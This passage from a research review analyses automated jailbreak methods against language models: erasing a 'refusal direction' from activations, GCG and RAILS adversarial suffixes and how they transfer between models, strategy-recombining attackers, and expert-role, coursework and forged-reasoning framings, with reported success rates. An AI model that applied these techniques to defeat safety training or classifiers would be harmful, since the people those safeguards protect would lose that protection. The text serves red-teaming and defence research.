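If the request has little influence on the markers, the model may not produce whatever normally triggers a refusal. Arditi and colleagues had found a candidate for that trigger. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and took the difference, which they call the refusal direction $r$. To erase it from an activation $x$, they subtract the part of $x$ that points along $r$:

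$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If an activation were (3, 4) and the refusal direction were (0, 1), erasing that direction from the activation would leave (3, 0).

The experiment covered 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

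The researchers then examined one adversarial suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. The requests produced a strong signal along the refusal direction, both on their own and when followed by random text of the same length as the suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the signal fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention components that contributed most to the signal normally draw on the request, but here they drew on the suffix instead. Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured the same shift of attention on many suffixes. Arditi and colleagues point out that their analysis covers a single suffix on a single model.

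Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals in 11 categories and found a different direction for each, although the safety-related ones were more alike. It attributes the pattern to a shared core plus components specific to each category. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other studies that challenge the idea. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

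Arditi and colleagues found that their adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but they cite earlier work in which such suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The separation of harmfulness and refusal could explain both results, since a suffix may stop the refusal while the model still recognizes the harm. If so, a defender might detect such attacks by reading the representation of harmfulness directly.

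### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix that suppresses refusal in general should work on requests it was not optimised for. Huang and colleagues ran GCG separately on 50 requests and then tried each suffix on all 50. When they used each suffix only on its own request, 34% of the attacks succeeded on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3. The best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests on Llama 2 and 18% on Llama 3. On Mistral 7B v0.2, the best suffix developed on another model raised the success rate from 22% to 82%.

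An average suffix did better on the whole set of requests than the suffixes did on the requests they were optimized for. This would be impossible if GCG found the best suffix for each request. Huang and colleagues conclude that the search usually stops far from the best solution and that its results vary a lot from run to run. Part of the 88% therefore comes from picking the luckiest of 50 runs. The request matters too, because some requests reliably produced better suffixes than others when the researchers restarted the search ten times.

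Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were this general, which may be why studies disagree about transfer. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, described the transfer of jailbreaks between models as limited.

To target refusal directly, Huang and colleagues added the refusal direction to the loss:

$$\mathcal L(x)=-(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid x)+\beta\sum_h(\hat r\cdot h)^2$$

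The first part is GCG's loss for a desired response $y$, and the second penalises every activation $h$ at the last input token that points along the refusal direction. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. On Llama 3, this raised the suffixes' success rate on the requests they were optimised for from 2% to 58%. Suppressing refusal on one model does not always suppress it on another. The same suffixes worked on 82% to 90% of requests on Vicuna and two Mistral models, but on only 8% on Llama 2.

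They then chose one attack text developed on Llama 3 and sent it to commercial models with 50 new requests. The results on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, show how much of the attack's success came from the search and how much came from people.

| Starting text | Usual loss | With the refusal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary text (GCG) | 2% | 22% |
| Human-written jailbreak (AutoDAN) | 56% | 76% |

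The refusal penalty added 20 points in both rows, while starting from a human-written jailbreak added 54. AutoDAN also searches differently from GCG, so the starting text may not account for all 54 points. Still, the attack that transferred best to GPT-4o depended heavily on a human-written framing.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar result inside the model, where handwritten jailbreaks also dominate the markers, though less than GCG's suffixes do. When they started GCG from a handwritten jailbreak, dominance was higher from the start, and the resulting suffixes were mostly about as general as those found with the added reward. So part of what GCG finds may be a stronger version of what handwritten jailbreaks already do.

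### Search from random tokens

Language models used as attackers were probably trained on text about jailbreaks, so they may be recalling their prompts. Nurlanov and colleagues built a search without this prior knowledge, called RAILS, which starts from random tokens and changes them at random. It needs the target model's token probabilities but no gradients. In each round it tries about a thousand random changes and keeps the one that makes a compliant opening most likely. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests on Llama 2, about as often as GCG with the same number of evaluations.

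The search also saves every candidate. Choosing the final attack prompts from different stages of the search, not only those with the lowest loss, raised the success rate to around 80%. The low-loss prompts were often nearly identical and tended to produce the opening without the answer.

RAILS doesn't depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens, so it can search on several models at once. Suffixes developed on three open models worked for 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 12.2% to GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing one of the three source models raised the GPT-4 Turbo rate to 22.0%. The attack could use up to 20 suffixes per request, and all of these targets date from 2024 or earlier.

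Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models than suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens, although the longer ones worked better on the model they were developed on. The extra tokens seem to exploit peculiarities of that model, so the part of a suffix that works across models may be only a few tokens long.

Nurlanov and colleagues read the suffixes and found six recurring strategies: role-play, overriding instructions, imitating code, technical jargon, unusual formatting and distorted language. They write that the search "automatically rediscovers sophisticated jailbreak primitives". People had already described all six. If a blind search finds the same techniques, they probably exploit real weaknesses in the models and aren't just habits that attackers copy from each other.

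The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People easily see meaning in scrambled text, and a suffix that contains a word like "character" may look like role-play without working as role-play. The researchers don't report deleting the fragment they took for role-play, or replacing it with an unrelated one of the same length, to measure whether the suffix still worked. They also leave open why some changes generalise better than others. The search itself drew partly on human ideas, because the goal of a compliant opening came from handmade jailbreaks.

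The one-bit search also produces text that looks random, and Davies and colleagues found that it, too, carries over from one request to others. In a test with a simple classifier made from GPT-4.1-nano, success on other requests rose steadily as the search improved the attack on a single request. They relate this to the findings about GCG's suffixes. But the one-bit search attacks classifiers, which flag text rather than refuse requests, so a refusal direction may not be involved.

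### Transformations and recombined strategies

A program can easily apply encodings and ciphers to any request, but they transfer less well between models. For example, h4rm3l's best program for Llama-3-70B almost never worked on Llama-3-8B. One reason may be that a target must be able to decode the text before it can answer. All the attacks were built from known techniques, though some combined them in new ways.

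Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAR* that methods working with text tend to produce prompts with similar meanings. To get beyond familiar combinations, STAR represents existing strategies as activations, extracts their principal components (the directions in which the strategies differ most) and recombines these into new strategies. A second module turns each new strategy into a prompt. The researchers report higher success rates and more varied strategies than earlier methods.

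This kind of search can only vary strategies in the ways that the known strategies already differ. For example, suppose two numbers describe each strategy, one for how much it appeals to authority and one for how much it uses fiction. Three known strategies are at (4, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 4). They all lie on one line, so they have only one principal component, which trades authority against fiction. Moving along it can produce (3, 1), an untried mixture, but never (4, 4), which uses a lot of both. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and allow many more mixtures, but the same limit applies. Any other kind of strategy would have to come from the module that writes the prompts.

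*ASTRA* (2025) describes an attacker that stores effective strategies and records ineffective ones to avoid. Its library of effective strategies kept growing during the attacks, and the strategies carried over to other datasets and models. This growth shows that the attacker kept finding strategies its program classified as different, but not that any would be new to a person. AutoDAN-Turbo's library also grew, mainly through variations on familiar ideas.

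### Expert roles and coursework

Attackers trained with Curriculum of Models write ordinary sentences, so it is easier to say what they learned. Burzyński and colleagues read successful prompts from attackers trained separately on different tasks against Gemma 4 31B with written reasoning. Many prompts gave the target the role of a scientific expert, professor or tutor. They often presented the request as teaching or coursework, where a complete, step-by-step answer is normal. In others, the attacker claimed to need accuracy for academic research or quality control.

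In one successful run, the attacker wrote openly hostile scenarios against weakened versions of the target, then moved to academic ones as training restored the target's refusals and brought it closer to the original. The hostile scenarios probably stopped working, so the change suggests that the target's responses influenced what the attacker learned.

Convergence between separate runs is weaker evidence of a real weakness in the target than it looks, because these runs had a lot in common. They all started from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and prompts that asked for fiction earned no reward. That removed a major alternative, since fiction was the most common family among the successful tactics of Zymet and colleagues' exploring bandit. The judge also required practical detail, which favours a framing in which detail is expected.

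The starting model can determine which framings the attacker ends up using, even when others work better. In the simplified model of training used earlier for mode collapse, suppose the attacker starts with expert roles in 30% of its prompts and some unusual framing in 0.1%. If both succeed equally often, expert roles remain 300 times as common throughout training. If the unusual framing succeeds 50% of the time and expert roles 30%, the unusual framing becomes as common after about 29 updates. But at the start it would appear in only 6% of groups of 64 prompts, so an actual attacker might stop producing it before training reinforces it.

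Training attackers from different base models against several targets would show whether the convergence comes from the target or from the attacker's pretraining. It comes from the target if all the attackers arrive at expert roles on Gemma and at a different framing on another target. If each attacker instead uses its own framing on every target, the framing reflects its pretraining. GPT-Red's training gives some support to the target explanation, since an attacker trained against several defenders adapted to each of them.

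Expert roles fail the fourth test anyway, because Burzyński and colleagues compare them to persona prompts that people had already documented. They base the finding on reading examples, give no counts, and don't report whether a successful prompt still works without the role.

### Forged reasoning as the closest case

The fake chain of thought does better on the four tests than anything else the automated attackers found. It works on many requests and several models, and it mostly fails once rewording removes the style of the target's reasoning. Someone could also write a new fake chain of thought from Ye and colleagues' explanation of the attack without seeing an example, which isn't possible with a GCG suffix.

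It is weakest on the test of novelty, because people published the attack first, though GPT-Red may have found it on its own. Impersonating a trusted source is also a very old form of fraud. The new element was that the trusted source can be a model's own reasoning.

### Shared weaknesses or recombined knowledge

One reading of this evidence is that search finds weaknesses that many models share and that people had not described. Three findings support this reading: blind token search succeeds without any knowledge of jailbreaks, suffixes developed on one request often work on others, and researchers can trace part of their effect to a specific change inside the model. If this reading is right, the low success rates on some models mean that search is still poor at finding general attacks, as Huang and colleagues argue about GCG.

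The other reading is that search mostly recombines material from pretraining and libraries of methods. Results from language models that write or design attacks support this reading. Claudini's agents mainly merged published algorithms, AgenticRed repeatedly returned to three published techniques, and Curriculum of Models arrived at familiar personas. Even attacks that normally start from random tokens transferred better to GPT-4o when they started from a human-written jailbreak instead.

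The interpretations mostly concern different levels, so they conflict less than they seem to. Above the token level, the evidence favours the view that attackers recombine known techniques, though forged reasoning may be an exception. At the token level, search finds strings that no person would have written. These count as a new technique if one judges by the string, but less clearly if one judges by the mechanism, because handwritten jailbreaks seem to use part of the same mechanism.

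Automated attackers seem to have the largest advantage over people where progress takes thousands of small trials, while people still supply many of the broader ideas. Davies and colleagues write that people routinely get past models' safety training, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) among others, but struggle against dedicated classifiers. Their own one-bit search got past two such classifiers but needed a human-written jailbreak for the models those classifiers protected. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human red-teamers, partly because it could test many drafts.

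To test whether an attacker has found a technique that people can use, researchers could describe the supposed technique in a sentence or two, without examples, and give the description to people or models that have never seen the attack. This group would write prompts for new requests, and a control group would do the same without the description. If the first group succeeds more often, the attacker has found a technique that people can state, and developers can train models against it instead of against a list of prompts. GCG's suffixes would almost certainly fail this test, since knowing that a suffix should draw attention away from the request doesn't tell anyone which tokens will do it.
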